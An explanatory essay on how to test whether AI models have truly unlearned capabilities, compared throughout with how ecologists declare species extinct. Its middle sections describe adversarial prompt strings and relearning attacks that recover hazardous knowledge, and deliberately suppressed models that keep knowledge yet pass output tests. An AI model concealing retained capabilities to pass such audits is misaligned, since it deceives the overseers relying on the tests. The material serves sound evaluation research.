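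Sorting sightings into certain and uncertain transfers to AI models better than the statistics do, because the timing of successes is uninformative for a frozen model. The equivalent of a certain sighting would be an output that a model without the capability could hardly produce, such as a long passage recited word for word. A correct choice from four options would be uncertain. Testers should write the rule down before they start, because they may be tempted to judge successes that embarrass the developer more strictly than the rest. They can also report the result with and without the uncertain successes. *When dates disagree*, a study of the extinct great auk, similarly ran the separate-rate model on different combinations of specimens, confirmed sightings and unconfirmed sightings.

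### Lucky guesses and grading errors

A model that knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest gets a fraction

k + (1 − k)/4

of four-option questions right. An accuracy of 40% therefore corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers. On a test of 100 questions, a model that knows none will get 33 or more right about 4.5% of the time. And blind guessing is the least a tester should allow for, because a model can often rule out implausible options without knowing the answer.

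Grading errors are less visible. Suppose the grading program accepts 0.5% of wrong answers. In 1,000 attempts on a model without the capability, testers should expect about five apparent successes, and they have only a 0.7% chance of seeing none. Anything from one to nine would be unremarkable. If testers counted every apparent success as a valid sighting, they could almost never declare a capability extinct from a test of this size.

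If the capability did survive, with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of apparent successes in 1,000 attempts rises from five to six, of which one is real. Testers would need roughly 30,000 attempts to tell the two cases apart reliably by counting, even if they knew the grader's error rate exactly, which they rarely do. If they check 200 of the grader's decisions on wrong answers and find no mistakes, then by the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15 false successes in 1,000 attempts.

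Reading the six answers takes much less work. A person can usually see that the grader accepted a list of guesses that included the right one, or an answer that only repeated the question. A second automatic grader helps if its errors are independent of the first's, since both would then wrongly accept only 1 in 40,000 answers. But two language models may well wrongly accept the same answer.

Repeated sampling makes the problem worse, because one false success is enough to mark a question as leaked. If a grader wrongly accepts 0.5% of incorrect answers and each question is sampled 128 times, 47% of questions would appear to leak even if the model retained none of the answers. The grader in the leak@k experiments on TOFU must have had a lower error rate on at least some kinds of answer, since the RULE model appeared to leak on only 4% of questions.

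### When the test supplies the knowledge

Testers can give the answer away without noticing. A multiple-choice question includes the answer among its options, and a leading question may need only a yes. Zhili Feng and colleagues (not the Feng who worked with Stiller on memorised secrets) argue that many tests of unlearning give answers away in subtler ways, so that a success can't show whether the old knowledge survived.

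One of their targets is an automated attack that searches for a string of 100 tokens to put in front of each question. In earlier work by other researchers, testers optimised such a string on fewer than ten examples, and it raised an unlearned model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information involved. Choosing among four options takes two bits, so getting 55% of about 1,300 answers right takes roughly

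1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. In principle, the string could contain all those answers.

The calculation shows that the string could hold the answers, but not that it does. The optimiser was given fewer than ten questions, so the only obvious source for the other 1,290 answers is the model under attack. If the answers came from the model, they were still stored in it.

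Feng and colleagues ran an experiment in which the answers had a source other than the model being tested. They trained a copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the test questions until it overfitted, used this copy to optimise a string on seven questions, and gave the string to the original model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge of the forget set. But the original model had never unlearned anything, so the string may have helped it use biology it already knew. Optimising a string on a copy without the extra training would help separate the two explanations.

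Their fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the benchmark. As with the decoders trained on TOFU, some of the gain could also come from training on other questions about the same author, or the model may have become better at multiple-choice questions in general. Under any of these explanations, a tester could mistake the same improvement in an unlearned model for returning knowledge.

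### Successes in only one format

The result also depends on whether testers compare the probabilities of the letters A to D or look at the text of the answers. With the optimised string, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy on the biology questions when the model only had to pick a letter, but 26.3% when they judged what it wrote. Fine-tuning restored the original accuracy when they scored letters, but not when they scored the probability of the answer's text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO.

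A third experiment searched for the shortest added text that would make a model give the right answer. When the model had to pick a letter, RMU and NPO both made the right answer slightly harder to elicit than in the original model. When the model had to write the answer out, RMU made it harder on the biology and hacking questions, but NPO tended to make it easier. A tester's conclusion about NPO would therefore depend on which task they used.

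The retraining format can also hide knowledge. Retraining restored accuracy with fewer examples when its format matched that of the unlearning data, so a tester who used a different format might see no recovery and declare the capability gone. Feng and colleagues therefore think current tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning worked.

Feng and colleagues propose that tests should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways people will actually use it. In practice, testers would state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add, and report results across several answer formats. They also recommend tests of memorisation as a demanding standard. If a model still has a passage memorised, unlearning failed, but if it doesn't, the question remains open. This is similar to the ecologists' distinction between certain and uncertain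 sightings.

A budget in bits is a crude safeguard, because the relevance of the information matters more than its amount. A 20-token hint can reveal a complete answer, while training a model on a long cookbook adds far more than 1,500 bits, none of which would help it answer questions about viruses.

Relearning tests can largely avoid the objection that they teach the model the answers if they use material unrelated to the facts being tested. Feng and colleagues cite a case in which five examples from outside the forget set raised an RMU model's accuracy on hazardous biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to a third of the questions. Deeb and Roger's design also checks that knowing some of the facts doesn't help a model guess the others. The objection is harder to answer for skills and for benchmarks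 like TOFU, whose questions share patterns, so testers need a comparison model in those cases.

### Working out a forgotten algorithm

A success can also come from reasoning. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made language models forget well-known algorithms and tested whether the models could work them out again. The revised version of the study covers 20 algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters.

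For each algorithm, they trained a model to give readable answers that didn't reveal it, with another language model as judge. Afterwards, on average, between 90% and 96% of answers to questions about the algorithms revealed nothing. They then set programming problems with time limits that only an efficient method could meet. The model could run code and, after a failed submission, get feedback from a verifier, which was normally the same unlearned model in another role. They ran 128 trials per algorithm at each of three hint levels. The table shows the average success rates.

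| Unlearned model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Success with step-by-step hints is poor evidence that the capability survived, because the prompt describes the algorithm. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never reversed the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a rearrangement of text used in compression, when given no hint or a general one, but it succeeded every time with step-by-step instructions. With the same instructions, the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded in 37.5% of trials and the original model in 0.8%, so these trials mainly measured how well a model follows a description.

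Successes without hints are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their unlearning may leave knowledge behind, so they treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on the ability to reinvent. After unlearning Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths through a network, Gemma still revealed the method in about 26% of its answers to direct questions. Its 88% success rate on the programming problems may therefore be partly memory. Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing when asked directly about Kadane's algorithm, a short method for finding the run of numbers with the largest sum, but it solved 96% of those problems. That looks more like reasoning, although the direct questions could have missed a suppressed memory.

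Without hints, all three models failed to recover the same nine algorithms, which were mostly the harder ones. We would expect this if the models were reasoning from scratch, since difficult ideas are harder to rediscover. But their failures don't prove that the knowledge was gone. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues blocked four models from writing an algorithm's name without changing the models' parameters, and recovery still fell by 23 percentage points on average.

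### Does rederivation count as survival?

Under the working definition, a success is evidence that the capability survived only if the unlearned model does better than a model that never had the capability. If a model that never learned Kadane's algorithm also solves 96% of the problems, the capability is extinct in the unlearned model, even though anyone can obtain it. If the comparison model solves only 20%, something survived. Zhao and colleagues had no comparison model because training one from scratch would have cost too much.

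A company that promises to remove the influence of certain documents may have kept its promise even if the model later rederives the same conclusion from other material. The case is less clear for personal data, since someone who wants her phone number deleted may not care whether the model remembered it or guessed it. Long texts are easier to judge, because reasoning is unlikely to reproduce a page of a novel word for word. If the model does reproduce one, it almost always means the text survived, the model saw another copy, or the test supplied it.

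A safety claim is different, because an attacker can use a working procedure wherever it came from. If a model can reconstruct a dangerous procedure from ordinary science, deleting the procedure satisfies the definition of extinction but does little to reduce the danger. The developer would have to rely on other safeguards or also remove some of the underlying science, which would make the model less useful to legitimate users.

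Safety tests should give the model whatever help an attacker could give it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5% of trials without a verifier, 30.1% when it checked its own work and 36.6% with feedback from a stronger model, though it recovered the same number of algorithms in all three conditions. Larger models would probably rediscover more, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will also fail to reconstruct what a small one couldn't.

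## How can an extinction test itself be checked?

Testers can measure a test's error rates by running it on models already known to have the capability or never to have learned it. Models that have it are positive controls, and the share of them in which the test fails to find it is the rate of false absences. Models that never learned it are negative controls, and the share of them in which the test reports it is the rate of false sightings, whether these come from lucky guesses, grading errors or knowledge that the test supplied.

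Ecologists rarely have either kind of control. To measure how often a survey misses the last few ivory-billed woodpeckers, they would need a forest where they already knew a few were alive. Clements and colleagues used laboratory populations instead, but single-celled organisms in a dish are a poor model of woodpeckers in a swamp forest. AI researchers can make both controls by training one model with the material and another without it.

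In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) used such controls to compare 12 measures of forgetting. They trained 30 versions of Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, in formats such as biographies and question-and-answer pairs, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. For each measure, they calculated how often a random model with the knowledge would score higher than a random one without it, where 50% is chance. The result was 79% for ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap with the right answer, and 95% for Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 measures.

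A positive control can also retain only a small part of the capability. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) describes an audit of a retrieval model that was supposed to forget 676 people. To test the audit, the researchers deliberately kept 14 of them, about 2%. When they ranked all 676 by how well the model seemed to remember them, all 14 were in the top 15.

### Invented facts in 45 small models

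The most thorough check of this kind is *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, which Sen Yang and Yuen-Hei Yeung published in July 2026. They used nine language models from five families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model further on ordinary text mixed with eight new facts about made-up words. The goal was to remove four of the facts and keep the other four, because a developer who didn't have to keep any could succeed trivially by going back to the model from before this training.

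The negative control, or reference, was trained the same way, but without the four facts to be forgotten. The positive control was the model that had learned all eight facts. Yang and Yeung repeated this with five random seeds per model, for a total of 45 model-seed cells. They then applied several unlearning methods at various settings to produce 820 unlearned candidates.

They first tried an absolute certificate with three conditions. A candidate had to show no detectable knowledge of the forgotten facts, and its loss on the kept facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. (Loss measures how improbable the model finds the right answer, and one nat less makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable.) The third condition, a round trip, required the candidate to relearn the forgotten facts and end up within 0.5 nats of the positive control on the kept facts and ordinary text.

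Only 3 of the 820 candidates met all three conditions, but this is weak evidence against unlearning, because the reference, which had never seen the forgotten facts, met all three in only 1 of the 45 cells. It passed the knowledge check in 43, the limit on loss in 11 and the round trip in 7. Even the positive control, which had learned the kept facts and unlearned nothing, exceeded the loss limit in 41 cells, because these models never memorised the facts well enough to meet it. It also failed its own round trip in 31, largely because extra training makes any model drift. Yang and Yeung dropped the certificate, which almost no model could meet.

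A more common criterion, which compares an unlearned model with a retrained one on the phrasings used in training, erred in the opposite direction. On new phrasings of the forgotten facts, candidates that did well by this criterion still had losses averaging 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, a factor of about 17 in probability.

### When the comparison group is wrong

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found another test that failed its negative control. A membership test compares a model's loss on deleted records with its loss on records it never trained on. An AUC of 0.5 means the test can't tell the two groups apart, and evaluators often take this as evidence of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. For scientific abstracts, the retrained models had AUCs of 0.47,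 close to chance. For books, the AUCs were 0.12 and 0.26, so the test sharply separated the two groups though the models had been fine-tuned on neither.

The two groups of books came from different populations, and the test was apparently detecting that difference. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the comparison books with unused ones from the same pool as the deleted books, the AUC rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They tried this on only one model, and after seeing the first result, but the change shows how a badly matched comparison can make a real deletion look like a failure.

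They also measured how much a model changes when nobody deletes anything. Repeating the original fine-tuning with new random choices hardly affected the loss on the 200 records. A routine update with new material moved the loss 13% of the way towards the retrained model's loss for abstracts, and 6% for books. A small change in the expected direction after unlearning is therefore not evidence that the unlearning caused it.

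### How many never-learned facts a test needs

Yang and Yeung kept the knowledge check from their certificate and call it a screen. For each of the four supposedly forgotten facts, it takes the candidate's loss on phrasings absent from training and subtracts the base model's loss, since the base model knew none of the facts. It does the same for invented facts that no model ever learned. If the candidate has forgotten the four facts, the two sets of differences should be mixed together. If it still knows them, the differences for those facts should be lower.

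A rank test measures how surprising the order is. With m forgotten facts and n never-learned ones, there are C(m + n, m) ways to choose which places in the ranking the forgotten facts occupy, all equally likely if the candidate treats both kinds alike. The strongest possible evidence of surviving knowledge is that the forgotten facts fill all the lowest places, which has a probability of

1/C(m + n, m).

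No result can have a smaller p-value than this, however well the model remembers. With K candidates and an overall error rate α, the first rejection needs a p-value of at most α/K, by the same correction as for many capabilities. The test can therefore reject a candidate only if

C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α.

Yang and Yeung's exact test compared four forgotten facts with four never-learned ones and rejected none of the 820 candidates. It could not have rejected any. Four against four gives only 70 arrangements, and some cells had 20 candidates, so they needed at least 400 at α = 0.05. A tester who didn't know about this limit might have reported 820 successful erasures. With 16 never-learned facts there are 4,845 arrangements, and the test rejected 498 candidates.

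Comparing four forgotten facts with four never-learned ones would have been enough for a single candidate, since 1/70 is 1.4%. For 20 candidates, eight never-learned facts would have been enough. Never-learned facts are easy to add because the tester only has to ask the model more questions, whereas adding forgotten facts changes what the model has to learn first. Meeting the bound makes a rejection possible but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect weak traces of knowledge.

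### Controls that hide what they know

Yang and Yeung then ran the screen on models of known status, using new phrasings they had kept sealed until then. Besides the two basic controls, they included models in which the knowledge was still present but concealed.

| Model | State of the four facts | Passed the screen, out of 45 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Never learned | 44 |
| Positive control | Intact | 0 |
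| Router that sends questions about the facts to the base model | Intact but bypassed | 10 |
| Deliberately suppressed model | Intact but hidden | 28 |

The screen detected the router in most cells because the router's answers were inconsistent. The router's losses on the forgotten facts exactly matched the base model's, but its losses on the never-learned facts had drifted during training.

The suppressed model was harder to catch. Further checks against the reference exposed it in many of the cells where it had passed the screen, but in 12 of the 45 cells it passed all the output tests even though its knowledge was intact. These evasions were concentrated in two model families, so Yang and Yeung don't treat 12 in 45 as a general success rate. They think catching such a model requires further training or access to its internals.

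The choice of positive control therefore strongly affects how we read a pass. Suppose that, before the test, the capability is equally likely to have been removed or to be hidden as fully as in the suppressed model. A pass on the screen then leaves a 39% chance that it survived. The ordinary positive control never passed, so if we used it instead, we would put that chance close to zero. Testers who want to detect suppression have to measure false absences on suppressed models.

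Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made a hidden positive control without trying to trick a particular test. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model that had gone through the same imitation training learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so something must have survived from the bilingual model's earlier Korean training. They found the same pattern for multiplication and division.

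Even with 45 correct results out of 45, the screen could still miss up to 6.4% of models like the ordinary positive control, by the same formula that bounds a run of failed elicitations. That figure assumes 45 independent trials, but the results came from only nine different models, each with five seeds. If a model's five seeds always gave the same result, there would be only nine independent trials, and the bound would be 28%.

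### Why passing is not equivalence

The screen rejected 498 candidates and passed 322. Passing means that the screen did not detect clear evidence of surviving knowledge, which is weaker than showing that the candidate resembles a model without it. In the typical candidate that passed, the forgotten and never-learned facts still differed by 1.93 nats. Yang and Yeung also repeated the retraining of some references to measure how much chance alone changes them, and derived a typical tolerance of 0.93 nats. Only 28% of the candidates that passed were statistically equivalent to the never-learned state within that tolerance.

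To show equivalence, a tester first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter. The usual method, called two one-sided tests, then checks separately whether the data rule out a difference above δ and a difference below −δ. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ.

An invented example shows how an equivalence test differs from an ordinary significance test. An unlearned model succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts and a comparison model in 8 of 100. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 90% interval runs from about −3 to 11 percentage points, so the data don't establish equivalence within 5 points either. With 1,200 and 800 successes in 10,000 attempts each, the interval would run from about 3.3 to 4.7 points. The difference would then be statistically significant, yet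 the models would count as equivalent because the whole interval is within the 5-point margin. That margin might be acceptable for a trivia question but not for hazardous knowledge.

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) notes that unlearning researchers usually judge similarity by inspection instead of testing for equivalence. The study tested image classifiers on ten image classes, with an equivalence margin of 5 points. It estimated that its noisier measure would have required about 40 classes.

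The working definition of extinction requires only that the capability be no easier to obtain from the tested model than from the comparison model, so a one-sided test is enough to support a claim of extinction. Testing in the other direction is still useful, because a result far below the comparison model's suggests suppression.

### When the right answer is "unresolved"

Yang and Yeung replaced their absolute certificate with one based on the reference. A candidate had to pass the screen, match the reference on the forgotten facts, and do about as well as the positive control on the kept facts and the round trip. Both comparisons allowed for the variation they had seen between retrained models of the same family. Under the new certificate, 38 candidates in 15 cells passed, and none passed in the other 30.

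Most of these approvals depend on how noisy the retraining was. The Qwen family accounts for 29 of the 38. Its tolerance was 2.92 nats, so a typical forgotten answer could be about 19 times as probable as in the reference and still count as a match. When Yang and Yeung applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only four approvals remained. A tolerance based on retraining noise therefore makes approval easier where researchers know less about what a retrained model would look like.

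Sometimes a test can't give a meaningful verdict. On TOFU, Yang and Yeung had plenty of never-learned questions for comparison, and the screen rejected every candidate. Many TOFU answers are guessable from the style of the others, so even the official retrained model had a loss of only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten questions, compared with around 8 on the never-learned ones. No reasonable unlearning could have produced a loss near 8. The right verdict was "unresolved", as it was for the test that compared four facts with four others and could not reject anything.

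A test can also be too insensitive to detect a real deletion. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models to study the removal of single training examples. Each deletion was real because they had retrained without the example, yet many went undetected. In one experiment, 7.8% of the deletions became detectable only when the evaluator used more of the model's hidden features. An evaluator who sees no change after unlearning therefore can't tell from that result alone whether the unlearning failed or the test missed its effect.

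Some researchers now include this third verdict, "inconclusive", in their rules. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares an unlearned image classifier with ten retrained ones, using resampling to account for the variation among the ten. It reports a detected difference if at least 95% of the resampled comparisons fall outside the normal range, no sign of one if at most 5% do, and an inconclusive result in between. Gulati and Wunder call a method inconclusive if it passes with some random seeds and fails with others. With only two verdicts, testers would have to call such cases either extinct or surviving, and a developer would have an obvious reason to choose extinct.

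### What certified unlearning guarantees

Certified unlearning offers a mathematical guarantee in place of a test. It limits how far the unlearned model can differ from one retrained without the deleted data. Training and unlearning both involve chance, so the guarantee compares probabilities. In the version that Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) use in *The Unseen Threat*, it covers every set T of possible models and requires, in essence,

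P(unlearned model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model in T) + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. Here δ is a probability rather than an equivalence margin. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small additional difference that the ratio doesn't cover. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning*, give a similar definition for a model's predictions and credit it to Guo and colleagues (2020).

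A guessing game helps explain ε. Someone flips a fair coin to choose between the unlearned and the retrained model, hands over the chosen one, and asks which it is. If δ is zero, no strategy can be right more often than e^ε/(1 + e^ε). That limit is 52% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99% for ε = 5, so a certificate with a large ε guarantees very little.

With small parameters, the guarantee is stronger than any test result, because it also holds for tests that nobody has thought of. Whatever a tester does with the model, including further training, the probability of at least one success in n tries satisfies

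U(n) ≤ e^ε R(n) + δ,

where R(n) now refers to the retrained model and both probabilities average over the randomness in training and unlearning.

Matching a retrained model doesn't establish that a capability is absent, because the retrained model may have it too. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), a retrained model answered 77% to 85% of the questions about the deleted material, partly because the remaining data let it infer the answers. An unlearned model could match it perfectly, with ε and δ both zero, and answer just as many. In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) distinguish between removing listed records and removing a whole domain, such as toxic language, whose influence can persist through the remaining data.

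The guarantee is also loose for rare successes. If the retrained model succeeds once in a million tries, then ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 allow the unlearned model to succeed up to about 13 times in a million. Most of that allowance comes from δ. The same δ could instead allow one unlearning run in 100,000 to leave the capability completely intact.

Hsu and colleagues show that two individual models drawn from certified distributions can still disagree, especially on slightly altered inputs. In their experiments on image classifiers, more than 7% of forgotten images showed "residual knowledge", meaning that unlearned models tended to recognise a very slightly altered version of the image more often than retrained models did. The experiments covered existing unlearning methods generally, so the 7% is not a failure rate for certificates.

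For large language models, the more basic problem is obtaining a valid certificate. *WARP* (2025) points out that the proofs behind one certified method rely on assumptions that ordinary deep networks violate. The proofs also require that developers added noise throughout the original training. *SoK* describes newer methods with weaker assumptions but still treats certifying large deployed models as a goal.

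An audit can at least refute a false certificate. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the auditor randomly decides which batches of data to put in the forget set, runs training and unlearning, and then tries to guess the choice from the resulting model. If the guesses are right more often than the claimed ε allows, the true ε must be larger. Poor guesses don't confirm the certificate, since a better auditor might guess better.

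### How far the controls can be trusted

Yang and Yeung's models were small, and each had only four facts to forget. The facts were also planted shortly before the unlearning, which may make them easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, a model's initial training on general text. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) found planted facts more vulnerable to unlearning in Llama 2 7B. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in models that handle both images and text, and performance on the invented ones collapsed much faster. A method that removes planted facts may therefore fail on knowledge from pretraining. A test's error rates may also differ there, since knowledge learned from thousands of documents could survive in forms that four planted facts don't have.

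Pretraining a model without the material gives a better negative control. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) filtered the material out of the training data, and the resulting model took 350 steps of further training to reach the level of an unfiltered one, compared with at most 50 steps for a model unlearned with RMU.

A single retrained model is an unreliable standard, because retraining can produce many different models. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) describes a statistical test that could tell a retrained model from others retrained on the same data with a different batch size or half as many steps. None of these models had seen the deleted material, so a test that requires an exact match would wrongly reject them. The paper proposes testing instead whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original.

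The order of training also affects how a model unlearns. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, trained language models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The effect on mathematical accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between orders, and models that had learned the material last were usually the slowest to forget it. For a simplified linear model, they prove that gradient ascent on the data to be forgotten drives models with different training orders apart, so at most one of two such models can stay close to a given retrained model. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the data to be kept.

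Retraining can be too expensive even for models of moderate size. *UNO* (2025) compared relearning in unlearned and retrained image generators on two smaller datasets. The unlearned models recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits but more on celebrity faces. The researchers skipped this comparison on the much larger ImageNet because of the cost.

Gulati and Wunder point out that developers need retrained models only to validate a test, not to check every deletion. A company could therefore retrain a few small models, measure the test's errors on them, and then use the test on a large one. But neither they nor Yang and Yeung tested models with more than 1.7 billion parameters, so the error rates for larger models are unknown.

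## What evidence should a declaration of extinction require?

Even when testers know a test's error rates, someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable before declaring a capability extinct. Conservationists face the same decision about species. The IUCN's standard counts a species as extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the IUCN has not changed its standard since 2001 but has updated the guidelines for applying it 16 times.

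### What the Red List asks for

The IUCN guidelines (2019) require exhaustive surveys of all known or likely habitat across the species' historical range. The surveys must also span a period that suits the species' life cycle and take place at the right times of day and year, so daytime searches for a nocturnal frog would not count, however many people took part.

The standard is this strict mainly because people usually stop protecting a species once they believe it is extinct. If they are wrong, it may die out for lack of protection. Conservationists call this the "Romeo error", after Shakespeare's Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly thinks Juliet is dead. They first used the term for the Cebu flowerpecker, a Philippine bird. By the early 1950s ornithologists considered it extinct because they presumed none of its forest remained on Cebu. It turned up again in 1992, after 86 years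 without a record.

This strict standard also keeps many species that have probably died out off the list of extinctions. In 2008 the IUCN therefore added a "Possibly Extinct" tag for Critically Endangered species, its highest category of threat, that are probably extinct but might survive. A well-documented decline, a severe threat or an unsuccessful search suited to the species supports the tag. Inaccessible terrain, secretive habits, convincing recent reports and surviving habitat count against it. Assessors must set out the evidence on both sides, describe the searches and give the date of the last confirmed record. The guidelines recommend reviewing tagged species every five years.

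### Two estimates of extinction

Since 2019 the guidelines have also recommended estimating the probability of extinction in two separate ways. The records and surveys model is the one that Thompson and colleagues applied to the Alaotra grebe. The threats model ignores sightings and asks whether the known threats could have killed every member of the species. Experts estimate P(local), the probability that the threats were severe and lasting enough to wipe out the species where they occurred, and P(spatial), the probability that they covered its whole range. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of extinction is

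P(E) = P(local) × P(spatial).

Estimates of 0.9 and 0.8 would give 72%. Ornithologists were right that the flowerpecker could hardly survive without forest but wrong that all the forest had gone, so their mistake was in P(spatial).

*Inferring extinctions I* (2017), which introduced the threats model, asks experts to draw an "argument map" of the reasons for believing a species is extinct, the objections, and the evidence for each. The experts must consider only the threats, so that their estimate can be compared with one based on sightings and surveys.

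The guidelines recommend listing a species as extinct if P(E) is at least 0.9, and as possibly extinct if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.9. If the two models disagree and are about equally uncertain, the guidelines use the lower estimate. The grebe's surveys gave a P(E) of about 0.96, but only 0.89 with the experts' estimates at the low end of their ranges. So even before the threats were considered, the surveys did not clearly support listing the grebe as extinct.

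Letting the lower estimate decide discards some information but protects against one badly mistaken estimate. Suppose the threats alone make extinction 80% probable, and failed surveys would raise a 50% probability of extinction to 80%. Bayes' theorem would combine the two into 94%, but under the guidelines the figure stays at 80% and the species is classed as only possibly extinct.

When one model is much less certain than the other, IUCN allows assessors to take a weighted average instead. The weights can be either 1/range or 1 − range, where the range is the gap between a model's highest and lowest estimates. This choice can change the verdict. Suppose the threats model gives 0.95 with a range of 0.08, and the surveys model gives 0.70 with a range of 0.50. Weighting by 1/range gives 0.92, so the verdict is extinct, while weighting by 1 − range gives 0.86, so the verdict is possibly extinct.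 Both formulas also give more weight to the estimate with the narrower range, and overconfident experts give narrow ranges.

The thresholds come from weighing how bad different mistakes would be, as *Inferring extinctions III* (Akçakaya, Keith and colleagues, 2017) proposed. If the only possible mistakes were declaring a surviving species extinct and failing to declare an extinct one, a threshold of 0.9 would imply that the first was nine times as bad as the second. For a hazardous capability, a false declaration might be a thousand times as bad as a missed one, which would put the threshold at 0.999.

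A species above the threshold may still survive. To estimate the number of extinctions, the guidelines recommend adding up extinction probabilities instead of counting listed species, using 0.95 for any listed species without a calculated probability. By the same arithmetic, a developer who declares 200 capabilities extinct with 95% confidence in each should expect about ten to have survived.

### What persuades the experts

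Roberts, Hinsley and colleagues surveyed members of the IUCN's specialist groups in late 2018, before the guidelines recommended these thresholds (*Understanding the drivers of expert opinion when classifying species as extinct*, 2023). The 617 people who gave usable answers each made 12 choices among three hypothetical species, with the option of choosing none. The species differed in the quality of the data, the time since the last sighting, the speed of decline, how easy they were to detect and how much habitat remained.

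All five attributes mattered. In the simplest statistical model, good data had the largest weight (1.30), followed by rapid decline (0.93), a long time since the last sighting (0.92), scarce habitat (0.81) and easy detection (0.60). In a model that allowed for differences between respondents, rapid decline had more weight than good data (1.11 against 0.92).

Comparing the weights directly may also be misleading, because time and decline each had three levels while data had only two. The single weight given for three levels suggests that it applies to each step. If so, going from a recent sighting to a distant one had a total weight of 1.84 in the simplest model, more than going from poor data to good.

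Respondents who had worked on Red List assessments paid more attention to data, time and detectability than those who had not. But we can't tell from the survey whether experts weigh the evidence correctly, because its species were hypothetical and had no true status. The experts' reliance on population decline would be risky for unlearned capabilities, because a sudden drop in benchmark scores can also occur when a capability is suppressed but still present.

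### The snail that came back

The Aldabra banded snail shows that a declaration of extinction can be wrong even when the decline is real. Justin Gerlach, who announced its extinction, describes the case in Island Biodiversity's *Research on the impacts of climate change*. In the 1950s, visitors to Aldabra, an atoll in the Seychelles, brought home jars full of shells. Numbers fell sharply some time after 1976, a ranger collected the last known live snail in 1997, and searchers found none in 2005 and 2006. The only explanation Gerlach could find was a longer dry season, which he thought was killing the young snails. He published this conclusion in *Biology Letters* in 2007.

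Four researchers objected that same year in a comment that one of them later posted online (Hambler and Gibson 2022, *“Extinction” of Rhachistia aldabrae contested*). They pointed out that Aldabra has more than 150 square kilometres of land and that nobody had ever visited most of the snail's habitat. A Royal Society expedition also put about 50 person-years of research into the atoll between 1967 and 1977, but search effort then fell steeply.

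Gerlach had used Solow's constant-rate test, which assumes steady searching. The test gave a p-value of 0.23 when the critics added a specimen that Clive Hambler collected in 1988, and 0.20 when they also added his observations from 1981 and 1983. Neither result is close to significant. The critics also doubted the proposed cause, because the snail had survived drier years around the 1950s. They predicted that someone would find the snail again when resources allowed.

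*Biology Letters* rejected the comment after peer review. The IUCN declared the snail extinct in 2009, according to Carbon Brief's *Climate change and the extinction of the Aldabran banded snail*. The Possibly Extinct tag already existed and would have suited the snail well. The snail had declined steeply and searches had failed to find it, but it was small and much of its habitat was unexplored.

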